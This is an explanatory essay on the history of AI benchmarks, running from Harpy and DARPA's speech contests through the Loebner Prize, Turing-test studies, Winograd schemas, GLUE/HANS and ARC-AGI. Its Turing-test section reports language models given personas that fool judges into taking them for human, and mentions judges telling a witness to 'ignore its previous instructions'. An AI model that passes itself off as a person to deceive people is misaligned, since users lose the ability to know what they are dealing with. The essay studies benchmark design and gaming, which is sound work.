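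The system cut speech into short segments and looked for the route that matched them best. It worked from left to right, keeping several routes open, and after each segment it dropped any route whose score was too far below the best. If the best score was 80 and the permitted gap was 15, a route at 70 would survive and one at 60 would not. This method, called *beam search*, took longer when more routes had scores close to the best. It typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the network.

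Harpy's method depended on people keeping to the permitted sentences. Carnegie Mellon's other system, Hearsay-II, had a looser design in which separate programs for sounds, words and grammar posted their guesses in a shared workspace. Reddy writes in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that his group wanted Hearsay-II to respond even when speakers strayed from a predefined language, which Harpy could not be relied on to do. HWIM, from the engineering firm BBN, and a system from the System Development Corporation (SDC) also reached the final comparison. Erman and colleagues reprint the results.

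| System | Test sentences | Possible next words, on average | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 | 9% |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | | 46 | 26% |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% |

### Did Harpy meet the aim?

The winning Carnegie Mellon team thought the programme had met its goals, and on the written terms they had a strong case. Reddy, who led the team, called the programme one of AI's few five-year predictions to come true "on time and within budget". Erman and colleagues, Reddy among them, concluded that only the Harpy system had clearly met and exceeded the specification. Harpy used about a tenth of the permitted computing and worked in a noisier room than the goals required. Its restricted grammar was within the rules, because the study group had explicitly asked for a "highly artificial syntax".

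There are doubts about what the result showed. Harpy's 5 per cent error and HWIM's 56 per cent can't be compared directly, because HWIM took questions about travel budgets in a freer form of English. If each grammar offered its average number of choices at every word, Harpy's would allow about 33⁷, or 43 billion, seven-word sentences, and HWIM's would allow 196⁷, roughly 260,000 times as many. Hearsay-II offers a fairer comparison, because its builders tried it on two grammars. Its error nearly tripled with the harder one, although the 9 per cent error on the easier one was only two mistakes in 22 sentences. Five people is also a small number for a target that called for "many" speakers.

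Erman and colleagues gave several reasons why Harpy beat Hearsay-II. Harpy could search more of the possibilities, and it had better rules for the joins between words. It also took little computing to run, and its design was settled earlier, so the team could test and tune it far more. Erman and colleagues called its structure excellent for a highly constrained, simple language but expected it to be hard to extend to richer ones.

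Daniel Crevier gives a harsher account in his 1993 history of AI. He writes that ARPA had hoped for a system that could take spoken orders from a pilot, felt duped by one that needed the words in a particular order, and cancelled the contract in 1974. That date can't be right for the programme as a whole, since the team first demonstrated Harpy in September 1976. But ARPA let the work end that year and did not fund the follow-on that researchers wanted.

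The Harpy team did what the document allowed and said so, so it would be unfair to accuse them of specification gaming. The weakness was in the target, which limited vocabulary, error and computing but left the choice of grammar to each team. A team could therefore lower its error rate within the rules by choosing an easier grammar. If the sponsor really wanted a machine for pilots, the target written by its own study group did not describe one.

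### The common task method

The programme's managers also had no proper ranking of the systems, which Erman and colleagues called "extremely difficult" to compare because the tasks, speakers and recording conditions all differed. DARPA fixed this when it returned to speech in the mid-1980s. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits a programme manager, Charles Wayne, with ending a funding winter that Pierce's attacks had caused. The winter must have been interrupted, since ARPA's five-year programme fell in the middle of it. Wayne answered Pierce with evaluation, which Church calls a "glamour-and-deceit-proof" idea.

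Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who helped to organise the shared data, has described the resulting *common task method*. In outline it goes like this:

1. The sponsor and the researchers agree on a written definition of the task and a plan for scoring it.
2. The sponsor pays for a large set of recordings with correct transcripts. Every team gets one part for building its system and another for practice tests. The organisers keep a third part hidden.
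3. A neutral body publishes the scoring program at the start. In speech this was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
4. On a set date the organisers release the hidden recordings without their transcripts. Each team runs its system and sends back what the system produced.
5. The neutral body scores all the entries with the same program, and the teams meet to explain what they did. The next round uses new recordings.

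The statistician David Donoho reduces the method to shared training data, a set of competitors and a referee who keeps the test data hidden from them. No team can then choose an easier grammar or present only the sentences its system handles best.

The usual score in speech was the *word error rate*. The scoring program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript so as to need the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of mistake: wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and extra words (insertions, I). It divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript, N:

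word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a traveller says "do not cancel the trip to Chicago" and the machine writes "do cancel a trip to Chicago now".

| Spoken | do | not | cancel | the | trip | to | Chicago | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | do | | cancel | a | trip | to | Chicago | now |
| Mistake | | D | | S | | | | I |

There are three mistakes and seven spoken words, so the error rate is 3/7, or 43 per cent. Because extra words count as mistakes, a bad enough system can score above 100 per cent.

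The measure counts all words equally. If the machine had dropped only "not", the error rate would have been 14 per cent and the traveller would have lost the trip, whereas the harmless "Do not cancel that trip into Chicago" has an error rate of 29 per cent. In the tests Erman and colleagues report, Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of sentences but misunderstood only 9 per cent. The 1971 programme had set its target in terms of meaning. The new programme's target was narrower, but anyone with a transcript could check the score without arguing about what the speaker had meant. DARPA still tested for meaning in the early 1990s, when it also ran contests on air-travel questions in which the referee scored the answers that systems fetched from a flight database.

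### What it gained and what it discouraged

The gains in recognition were large. By 1990 Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had built Sphinx, which needed no tuning to the speaker, and tested it on DARPA's shared task with a vocabulary of 997 words. It recognised 96 per cent of words correctly when the grammar narrowed the next word to the equivalent of 20 equally likely choices, 94 per cent with 60 choices, and 71 per cent with no grammar. These results show how much of Sphinx's accuracy depended on restricting the grammar, and a similar breakdown would have been useful for Harpy.

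Organisers then made the tests harder, moving from read sentences to newspapers, broadcasts and telephone calls. In the mid-1990s good systems still got about four words in ten wrong on recorded phone conversations, while people got about one in 25 wrong. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent on a standard test of this kind, level with the professional transcribers it had hired. A twenty-year fall in errors on ordinary conversation is hard to explain as mere tuning to the test.

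Liberman adds that the method sustained funding because sponsors could see progress from year to year, and that free data and scoring let small groups take part. He also recalls some researchers complaining that it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

"Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates" (1996), by the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, argued that a really new method nearly always does worse at first than one the field has tuned for years. Researchers who have to show a lower error rate at the next evaluation will therefore avoid it. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI in general. It quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who likens machine learning to an evolutionary process that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible"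 and ignores the others.

Lotfi and colleagues give translation as their example. Researchers had proposed neural networks for it by 1997, but an older statistical approach, with years of engineering behind it, led on the shared tests until about 2014. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to scoring. Lotfi and colleagues accept that neural translation became competitive only once computers, data and training methods had improved, and that the benchmarks then confirmed its success. Slow computers would have held it back under any system of evaluation, but scoring probably reduced the number of people willing to work on it in the meantime.

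Shared data also narrowed the questions researchers asked, since they studied the speech they had recordings of. Triple Canopy's *how to own a pool and like it* describes a database that DARPA funded in the 1980s. Speakers read out mostly artificial sentences, including one that began "A sailboat may have a bone in her teeth", often in the stilted manner known as "lab speech". A recogniser could do well on these sentences and still reveal little about hesitation, interruption or tone of voice. The word error rate also did not depend on why a person had said something, the question LUNAR had been unable to answer.

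### The complaint that AI had retreated

By the 1990s some of the field's founders thought that AI researchers in general had given up the aim of general intelligence for more achievable targets and had forgotten doing so. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on one of the first mobile robots, wrote in 1995 that research had moved from general problem-solving to "performance programs", each competent in one small area. He hoped that general programs would return and use the specialised ones as tools. John McCarthy argued a year later that slow progress and the demand to exploit what already worked had led many people to redefine AI in ways that ruled out human-level machines. Marvin Minsky told an audience in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU had impressed many people around 1970 by discussing a table of toy blocks in English. In a 2004 email that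 Nilsson reprints, Winograd wrote that AI had taken on "much more doable goals" while the original ambitions remained decades away.

This was a shift in goals towards what could be reached, according to people who had been there from the start. Some of them had taken part in it. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) opens with a section on "Anticipated Milestones". Their laboratory depended on ARPA money, so it had to offer results that ARPA could check.

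Nilsson's remedy, in a 2005 article, was a target much closer to general intelligence. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, with an *employment test*. Machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do, so he proposed measuring progress by the share of those jobs they could do acceptably. Examples in his lecture slides included convention planners, housekeeping cleaners, receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than another proposed test, in which a robot would enrol at a university and earn a degree.

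The test's main strength is its breadth, since no single set of specialized techniques would cover both housekeeping and financial examination. But a team could in principle pass it one job at a time, by writing thousands of separate programs as narrow as Harpy. Nilsson saw this and argued for building general systems that could be taught any job, as a new employee is. Part of his aim therefore concerns how the machine works, which the share of jobs done doesn't measure. The test also gives researchers almost no day-to-day guidance, because every system in existence in 2005 would have scored close to zero, and even a good new idea would not have noticeably raised the score.

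The reply to the founders is that narrow, measurable work produced much of what later general systems are built from. Beam search, which the ARPA programme's Harpy system used, became standard in speech recognition and translation. Harpy took its single network from Dragon, James Baker's system, which modelled speech as a sequence of probabilistic steps. Dragon was slow, and by Reddy's figures it got about half its test sentences wrong. Harpy's builders dropped the probabilities, but researchers soon returned to them, and probabilistic methods dominated speech recognition for about thirty years.

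Later AI research owes more to a group at IBM that stayed out of the ARPA contest. Erman and colleagues mention in a footnote that IBM was pursuing a "somewhat different objective", with little reliance on the tight grammars that ARPA's teams used. Without such a grammar to limit the possible next words, Frederick Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM estimated which words were likely from large quantities of text. They also devised *perplexity*, the measure used in the Sphinx results, to express the difficulty of a recognition task as a number of equally likely next words. Today's large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their developers still use perplexity to track how well they do it. IBM's problem was as narrow as Harpy's, and its researchers also judged their work by error rates, but they had to work out how to predict ordinary word sequences, which the 1971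 specification let ARPA's teams avoid.

Translation, the field that ALPAC had nearly closed, supplied the other main ingredient. In 2014, translation researchers introduced attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh which earlier words matter to the one it is producing. Three years later, another group built the transformer, the design behind most current language models, around attention and argued for it largely with scores on shared translation tests. Lotfi and colleagues also tell this history, but they credit the linguists and translation researchers who kept working on their own problems, by their own standards, for decades while the rest of AI worked on other things. They may be right about where the idea came from, but the shared tests persuaded everyone else to adopt it.

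## Two tests of language understanding: the Loebner Prize and the Winograd schemas

DARPA's speech contests made progress measurable by reducing language to transcribing words. The British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a far broader test in 1950, in which a machine would have to hold a conversation about any subject. His idea later became an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, which rewarded superficial tricks. Other researchers responded with the Winograd schemas, a test made of single sentences that they expected to be harder to game, but machines have since done well on both kinds of test.

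### Turing's imitation game

Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test people could run. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, sets out the reasoning behind the Turing test. Everyone accepts that people are intelligent, and their conversation is good evidence of it. So if a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, the machine should be judged intelligent too. Turing offered this only as a sufficient condition, since an intelligent machine might still fail the test, for instance by doing sums faster than any human could.

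Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any human activity. His sample questions included a request for a sonnet, an addition problem and a chess problem. Because of this breadth, passing the test is much closer to the aim of general intelligence than winning a chess title is.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Contest organisers have sometimes treated this figure as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, points out that Turing gave the figure as a forecast, not as part of the criterion.

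### The contest of 1991

Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, had once planned to write a conversation program and realised he would have nowhere to prove it could pass the Turing test. He set up a prize on the condition that the contest take place every year and that somebody win each time. The first winner would get $1,500, and Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett headed the committee that designed the contest.

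The committee soon realised that no existing program had any chance of passing Turing's test, so it deliberately moved the goal towards what programs could reach. Each program and each human participant would have a single announced topic. The judges had to keep to that topic and respond naturally, as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee also recruited its judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science.

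The contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, with ten judges and six programs. The committee had planned for four human participants, but faulty equipment left only two. Press deadlines cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked all eight participants from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

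On average the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", came next and won the prize. Five of the ten judges took it for a person. A program about troubled relationships fooled two judges, and one that simulated a seven-year-old fooled one. In total, the judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 decisions. Three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a program. At least one judge thought no human could know so much about him.

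Some of these mistakes may have come from the scoring. The judges knew that at least two participants were human, so with exactly two humans present, a judge who mistook a human for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a human. Shieber, one of the referees, thinks this might explain one or two of the errors.

The programs were poor, and computer experts could easily spot them. Most relied on the methods of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1965 program, which reacted to keywords and turned people's statements back into questions. Shieber reports that when one judge mentioned the unpleasant weather and asked for a joke, Weintraub's program produced a stock remark about how everybody talks about the weather, then asked why the judge needed to say that he was ready for some fun.

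### Why "whimsical conversation" was unbeatable

A judge normally identifies a program by its nonsensical answers. The announced topic for Weintraub's program was whimsical conversation, which Shieber describes as a style rather than a topic. A whimsical person might also change the subject or reply with nonsense, so the usual method didn't work. When the program failed to understand a question, its reply looked like the whimsy its author had promised, and if it happened to say something apt, the judge could take that as a sign of a human mind.

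The ban on trickery removed the remaining ways to expose the program. At the press conference after the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have caught his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. He then suggested asking the same question several times. Both techniques were against the rules, and the referees had discussed the first one the night before.

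Shieber calls the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not distinguish PARRY from real patients. Critics said this was because paranoid people also give evasive and disconnected answers. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

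Weintraub's victory was an example of specification gaming by a person, and it broke no rules. Shieber thought Weintraub thoroughly deserved to win for finding the loophole. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same approach, on the topic "men vs. women", when only three programs entered.

The organisers later dropped the limit on topics, but entrants could still choose a character that judges would expect little from. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, a 1999 survey, the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that after 25 years of annual winners, nobody had won the prize for passing the full test.

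### Springs and aerofoils

Shieber objected mainly to the idea of the prize itself, which he compared with a prize that had worked. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-of-eight course. Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*.

In Shieber's view, the Kremer prize succeeded because it met two conditions. It had a clear purpose, to get people working on human-powered flight when nobody was, and its task was just beyond what engineers could already do. They understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the human body well enough, and needed to combine that knowledge in one machine. A prize can easily fail the second condition. Early in the twentieth century, when a flight of one metre could win an award, a Paris newspaper offered a prize that nobody ever won, for flying by muscle power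 from Paris to Versailles and back.

Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize met neither condition. Turing's test had a clear purpose, to provide sufficient evidence of intelligence. The prize's rules defeated that purpose, because a program could do well without being able to talk about most things or withstand hard questions. Limiting the topic also didn't clearly simplify the task, because it didn't limit what a speaker had to understand. A conversation about Washington can turn to crime, food, architecture or the marmosets in its zoo, though one referee thought such questions strayed too far from the city. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She said it was because he brooded, then returned to Shakespeare. Speech researchers had instead limited the task, for example to taking dictation.

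The full test was also much too far out of reach. Shieber imagines an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight, founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, so everyone else builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Meanwhile, scientists have learned much about anatomy and mechanics that will eventually make flight possible, but the contest results don't reflect it. The story was aimed at Robert Epstein, the contest's organiser, who had concluded from the 1991 event that conversation programs had barely improved in 25 years.

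Loebner replied that an annual prize gave people time to think about long-term goals, because they could enter again, and that weak early winners would encourage others to try. He also defended work on springs, noting that Mozart had complained of a painful ride in the mail coach to Vienna in 1781 and arguing that a serious attempt to fly with springs might have taught engineers about stress and strain sooner. Finally, he thought it was high time someone ran a test that philosophers had discussed for decades.

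He was right that work on a poor target can produce useful by-products, such as Harpy's beam search. But the contest gave its prize to the best program of the year, so a team whose ideas needed ten years to develop would probably win nothing in the meantime. The fall in entries from six to three suggests that weak winners did not attract many rivals. The contest was more useful for studying the test itself. It showed that restrictions on the judges' questions can decide the result, and that judges may take knowledge as a sign that they are talking to a machine.

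Shieber also concluded more broadly that any test easy enough for current programs would be too narrow to teach researchers much. His example was DARPA's contests in extracting information from texts, where entrants had moved towards simple keyword matching. He proposed an occasional prize modelled on the Nobel prizes, with experts choosing the most important discoveries. This would have rewarded the aerofoil, if the experts had recognised it. But it would also have made sponsors depend on researchers' opinions of one another's work, the problem that shared speech tests were introduced to solve.

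### Eugene Goostman and GPT-4.5

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused gaps in its knowledge and English. A third of the judges thought it was human after five-minute conversations. The organisers took their pass mark of 30 per cent from Turing's prediction. By that standard Weintraub's program had already passed in 1991, though under easier rules.

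*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a later and much more careful study, first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at their university and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. In each game, the judge used a split screen to chat with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The games had no set topic and no ban on trickery. In a later experiment, 205 people played 15-minute games.

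Some of the language models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the judge they were human and gave some background about the game. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA took part as a check on whether the judges were paying attention. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent.

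| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | |

Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time of the longer games, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. The extra time did not help the judges identify either model.

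### What a pass shows now

This is a pass on the usual reading of Turing's test, without the special rules that helped the programs in 1991. But the same table is evidence that the score measures something other than intelligence. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, although GPT-4o could write working software and ELIZA could not do arithmetic. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate without giving it any new knowledge or reasoning ability.

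The judges' behaviour suggests that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Judges who thought a witness was human because it didn't know something tended to be right. A machine in 1950 would have struggled to seem clever enough to be human, but a language model has to hide how much it knows. In UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

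Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Judges rarely used these strategies, so the accuracy may reflect the skill of those who did. Still, the 1991 committee had banned such tricks, and Weintraub had said that typing gibberish was the way to catch his own program.

Jones and Bergen deny that superficial tricks can explain the whole result. They argue that the judge compares the machine directly with a real person, so the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. This argument isn't convincing if judges rely on superficial signs, because a machine can then win just by using slang when the person writes formally.

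Some evidence suggests that judges rely on such signs. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, expecting the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Judges ended up right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. When they based a judgement on language, most often on colloquial Finnish, they were wrong significantly more often than right. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal life or of the known weaknesses of language models.

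ChatGPT 5.2 also wrote its own instructions for playing a human, apart from a rule about the length of its answers. Bergen had suggested that earlier models could act human but were less able to work out what that required, and this result is weak evidence that newer ones can do both. But 36 games are too few to show that the judges were guessing. The results are also consistent with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. A small study makes this kind of test easier to pass, because the model passes unless the judges do significantly better than chance.

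*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defends Turing against the charge that his test encourages machines to fool people, and attributes this and other common criticisms to an influential reinterpretation by Weizenbaum. The defence may be fair to Turing, whose argument depends on a judge who can explore any subject, but a lay judge who spends five minutes on small talk leaves most subjects unexplored. A model that passes under those conditions can be mistaken for a human stranger in a short online chat. This is a real achievement and matters to anyone worried about fraud, but it is only weak evidence of general intelligence. Passing a longer test with expert judges would be stronger evidence.

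### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an alternative to the Turing test that did not rely on conversation, deception or judges' impressions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the paper's five authors, had helped Levesque develop the alternative. According to the paper, Turing tests were hard to judge, and this had led to contests of doubtful worth and to victories for "clearly non-intelligent agents" such as Goostman.

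Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, whose thesis used a pair of sentences to show how much a reader must know to interpret a pronoun. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence, and because "they" advocated violence in the other. Changing the verb changes the meaning of "they" from the councilmen to the demonstrators, and a reader needs to know something about both groups to see why.

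The best-known Winograd schema is Levesque's own pair of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. People find both sentences easy to understand because they know how objects fit into containers.

The twin sentence is there to defeat simple rules. A program might always choose the noun nearest to the pronoun, or always choose the subject of the sentence:

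| Last word | Correct answer | Nearest noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | trophy | suitcase (wrong) | trophy (right) |
| small | suitcase | suitcase (right) | trophy (wrong) |

Each rule gets one of the two right, as does any other rule that ignores the word that changes, because it gives the same answer both times. The organisers planned to use only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a rule would score 50 per cent on average, the same as guessing. People score about 95 per cent.

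A program could still get the answer from the changed word without understanding the sentence. Levesque therefore ruled out pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. He also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting which words tend to occur together. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could choose the car just because "fast" tends to occur with "racing car".

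It was hard to write sentences that met all these conditions and still sounded natural. Davis wrote about three schemas an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. Researchers later found that 37 of these broke the rule about word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, but people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

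### From chance to 90 per cent

The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016 and ended before reaching real Winograd schemas. It began with 60 simpler pronoun problems, without twin sentences, taken from sources such as children's books. Six systems entered, and the best answered 58 per cent correctly. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for examples the organisers had already published, and did no better than chance on new ones.

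Scores then rose quickly with language models trained on huge amounts of text. Such a model can estimate how likely a word is in a given place, so a program can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase" and choose the one with the higher probability. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on the 273 sentences. In November another group reached 90.1 per cent with a model also trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers.

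Davis and his colleagues designed the Winograd schemas to test programs that were supposed to understand pronouns in general, and never intended anyone to train a system specifically for them. They published their sentences online, where they could end up in the training text of later models. Other researchers attributed part of the apparent progress to lenient scoring, unintended cues in the sentences and knowledge leaking in from the training text. When they corrected for these problems, the scores of existing models fell considerably.

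### Hofstadter's warning

Douglas Hofstadter, who had been disappointed to learn that chess didn't require thought, warned Davis in a February 2011 email that he expected the challenge to produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding of language. He wrote that Winograd's sentence was a great example but only one kind among thousands, and that a prize would draw clever engineers away from the general problem to that narrow one.

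Others had similar doubts. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system. Another researcher asked the creators whether success on their test alone would convince them that a machine was intelligent.

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the critics were right and that solving the schemas is no surrogate for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". They admit they once believed that a system with the knowledge to solve the schemas would know much more besides. The creators have since changed their minds about what success would show. Hofstadter had stated his view eight years before anyone came close. The forecasting site Metaculus still uses versions of the Winograd challenge and the Loebner contest in its question about when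 a weakly general AI will arrive.

Hofstadter's prediction was only partly right. The entrants of 2016 fit his description, since they built systems around the published examples, and they failed. The method that succeeded was much more general. It started with a language model trained to predict text of every kind, and the special training on pronouns came afterwards. Later versions of this method led to the models that now write programs and hold conversations. The score was therefore an early sign that the method was powerful, although it did not show that a machine had common sense.

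### GLUE, SuperGLUE and shortcuts

The same thing happened on a larger scale with GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that researchers released in 2018 to reward general ability over skill at any single task. One of the tasks was a version of the Winograd schemas. At first even systems based on BERT, Google's new language model, did no better on this task than a program that always gave the most common answer, but by June 2019 one system had reached 89 per cent. At about the same time, models passed the overall human score on GLUE, which came from people without expert training.

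Researchers replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks, and models passed its human score in less than two years. *Beyond rating scales*, a paper on language models in psychology, counted 20 models above human performance by September 2022.

An experiment in 2019 showed how a model could do well on one of GLUE's tasks for the wrong reason. In this task a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that models had learned to answer yes if the second sentence reused the words of the first. This shortcut usually worked on the benchmark, but it fails in cases such as when the first sentence says that the actor paid the doctor and the second says that the doctor paid the actor.

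They built a test called HANS from thousands of sentence pairs. The shortcut always suggests yes, but the correct answer is yes for only half of the pairs. BERT had scored about 84 per cent on the original task. On HANS it was nearly always right when the answer was yes, but when the answer was no it was usually wrong and did much worse than guessing. When McCoy and his colleagues added similar examples to the training data, the models did far better. The models could therefore learn the distinction, but little in the original data required it. Like Levesque's twin sentences, HANS is designed so that relying on the easy cue leads to wrong answers.

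### Common sense in newer models

Kocijan and colleagues were judging systems much weaker than today's. In 2022 they complained that language models often produced nonsense, and that models that solved a schema often couldn't pick the right explanation for their answer. A current chatbot can explain why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, but this alone is weak evidence of understanding, because hundreds of articles discuss that example and many of them were probably in the chatbot's training data.

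Scores on less famous questions have also risen, and tests of this kind are now close to saturation. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, where people get about 94 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it got 95.3 per cent, about the same as people.

Questions designed to mislead language models remained difficult for longer. SimpleBench is a set of multiple-choice puzzles about everyday situations, many of which include irrelevant details that suggest a calculation is needed. GPT-4o scored about 18 per cent on it in 2024, while a small group of people averaged about 84 per cent. By late 2025 the best model had reached about 76 per cent, and the gap may since have closed.

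These results make it hard to argue that language models lack common sense in the way the systems of 2019 did. They don't justify the original inference from a high Winograd score to common sense, because the models that first reached 90 per cent still failed at many other everyday problems. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and had not published them by the time of the 2022 history. Those would test a current model more fairly than published ones such as the trophy and the suitcase, although 60 more sentences about pronouns would cover only a small part of what people call common sense.

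## ARC-AGI, a benchmark built to resist training for the test

In November 2019, François Chollet, a researcher at Google, proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark that was meant to be impossible to practise for. The same month, a system trained on practice problems reached 90 per cent on the Winograd schemas. ARC is now called ARC-AGI and is in its third version. AI systems have scored above 90 per cent on all three versions, although the score on the third depends heavily on the harness.

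### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for many other things. A machine's developers can instead "buy" the skill, in Chollet's term, by writing their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's builders did, or by giving it far more practice than any person could get.

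He used a simple lookup table to illustrate how little intelligence a skilled program may need. The program stores many situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could play any video game well. Adding examples would improve its play but would not make it better at learning anything else. A real case was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

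Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for three things. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts. *Experience* is the practice it gets. *Generalization difficulty* is, roughly, how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and each spends an hour on an unfamiliar game. By this definition, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent. If the other reaches the same level after ten hours, it is equally skilled but still less intelligent.

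The paper also states the definition mathematically, using the length of the shortest program that can do a task. No general method can calculate that length, so the definition is hard to apply directly. Chollet wanted a definition that could guide research, and did not claim that his was the "one true" definition.

ARC is a practical substitute, designed to hold priors and experience constant and scored by the percentage of tasks solved. To make the test fair to both people and machines, Chollet designed its tasks to require only knowledge that people are thought to be born with. He took his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The list includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that agents pursue goals, along with basic knowledge of small numbers and simple shapes.

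### One puzzle

An ARC task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair consisting of an input and its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and construct the output for a new input, with every cell correct. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. The following puzzle is a smaller, invented version of one of Chollet's, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells.

| | Input | Output |
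|---|---|---|
| First example | R . . . B | . . . R B |
| Second example | B . . R . | B R . . . |
| Test | R R . . . B . | ? |

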